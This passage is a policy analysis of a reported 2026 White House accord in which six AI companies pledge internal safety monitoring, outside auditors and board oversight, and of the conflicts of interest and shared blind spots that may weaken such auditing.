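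Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it as well, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

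The committee should receive reports directly from the internal and external auditors and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This would give outside directors much of what Schuett proposed, plus a second opinion from the external auditors.

On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls.
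- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, in the words that The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes.

The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so a committee that meets in January may have no audit to discuss. The promises are also voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

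The published commitments do not settle who chooses the auditor either. For financial audits, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committees of companies listed in the United States responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. Before that, managers could often choose the firm that checked their accounts and reward it with other work. An AI developer could apply the same rule to safety audits without a new law. But at Meta and SpaceX, a founder who controls the votes could still replace the directors on the committee.

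### When the people who know are too close

People who understand advanced AI well enough to oversee it usually come from a small field, and many have worked for AI companies or hope to. METR, for example, evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has had oversight roles at both companies.

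These connections do not show that anyone has been lenient, and METR is unusually careful about money. It accepts no payment for its assessments and no donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and its page about itself. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies, and it needs their permission to assess them again.

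Other evaluators have closer business ties. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's evaluators also include Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of the company, which is hard to reconcile with a partnership of that size.

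Even honest experts may miss the same things if they learned the same methods. Suppose each of two evaluators overlooks a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only 9% of the time. If the second evaluator overlooks 80% of the flaws that the first one does, both overlook it 24% of the time, and a board gains little by hiring the second.

Working inside a company can also change how people judge it. Bank supervision, which Anthropic used as its model, has had this problem. In 2009, the Columbia University professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that examiners stationed at banks were often too deferential to them and reluctant to raise concerns. Full-time directors who spent every day with an AI developer's managers could easily become just as deferential and reluctant,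 and they would also be making the final decisions.

A board can limit this risk by having auditors and evaluators, rather than directors, work closely with the company, and by replacing some of those auditors and evaluators every few years. It could also bar evaluators from taking jobs at the company soon after assessing it. Some of the investigators could come from aviation or nuclear safety. They would know less about AI models than METR's staff, but would be less likely to share the field's assumptions and have less reason to want a job at an AI developer.
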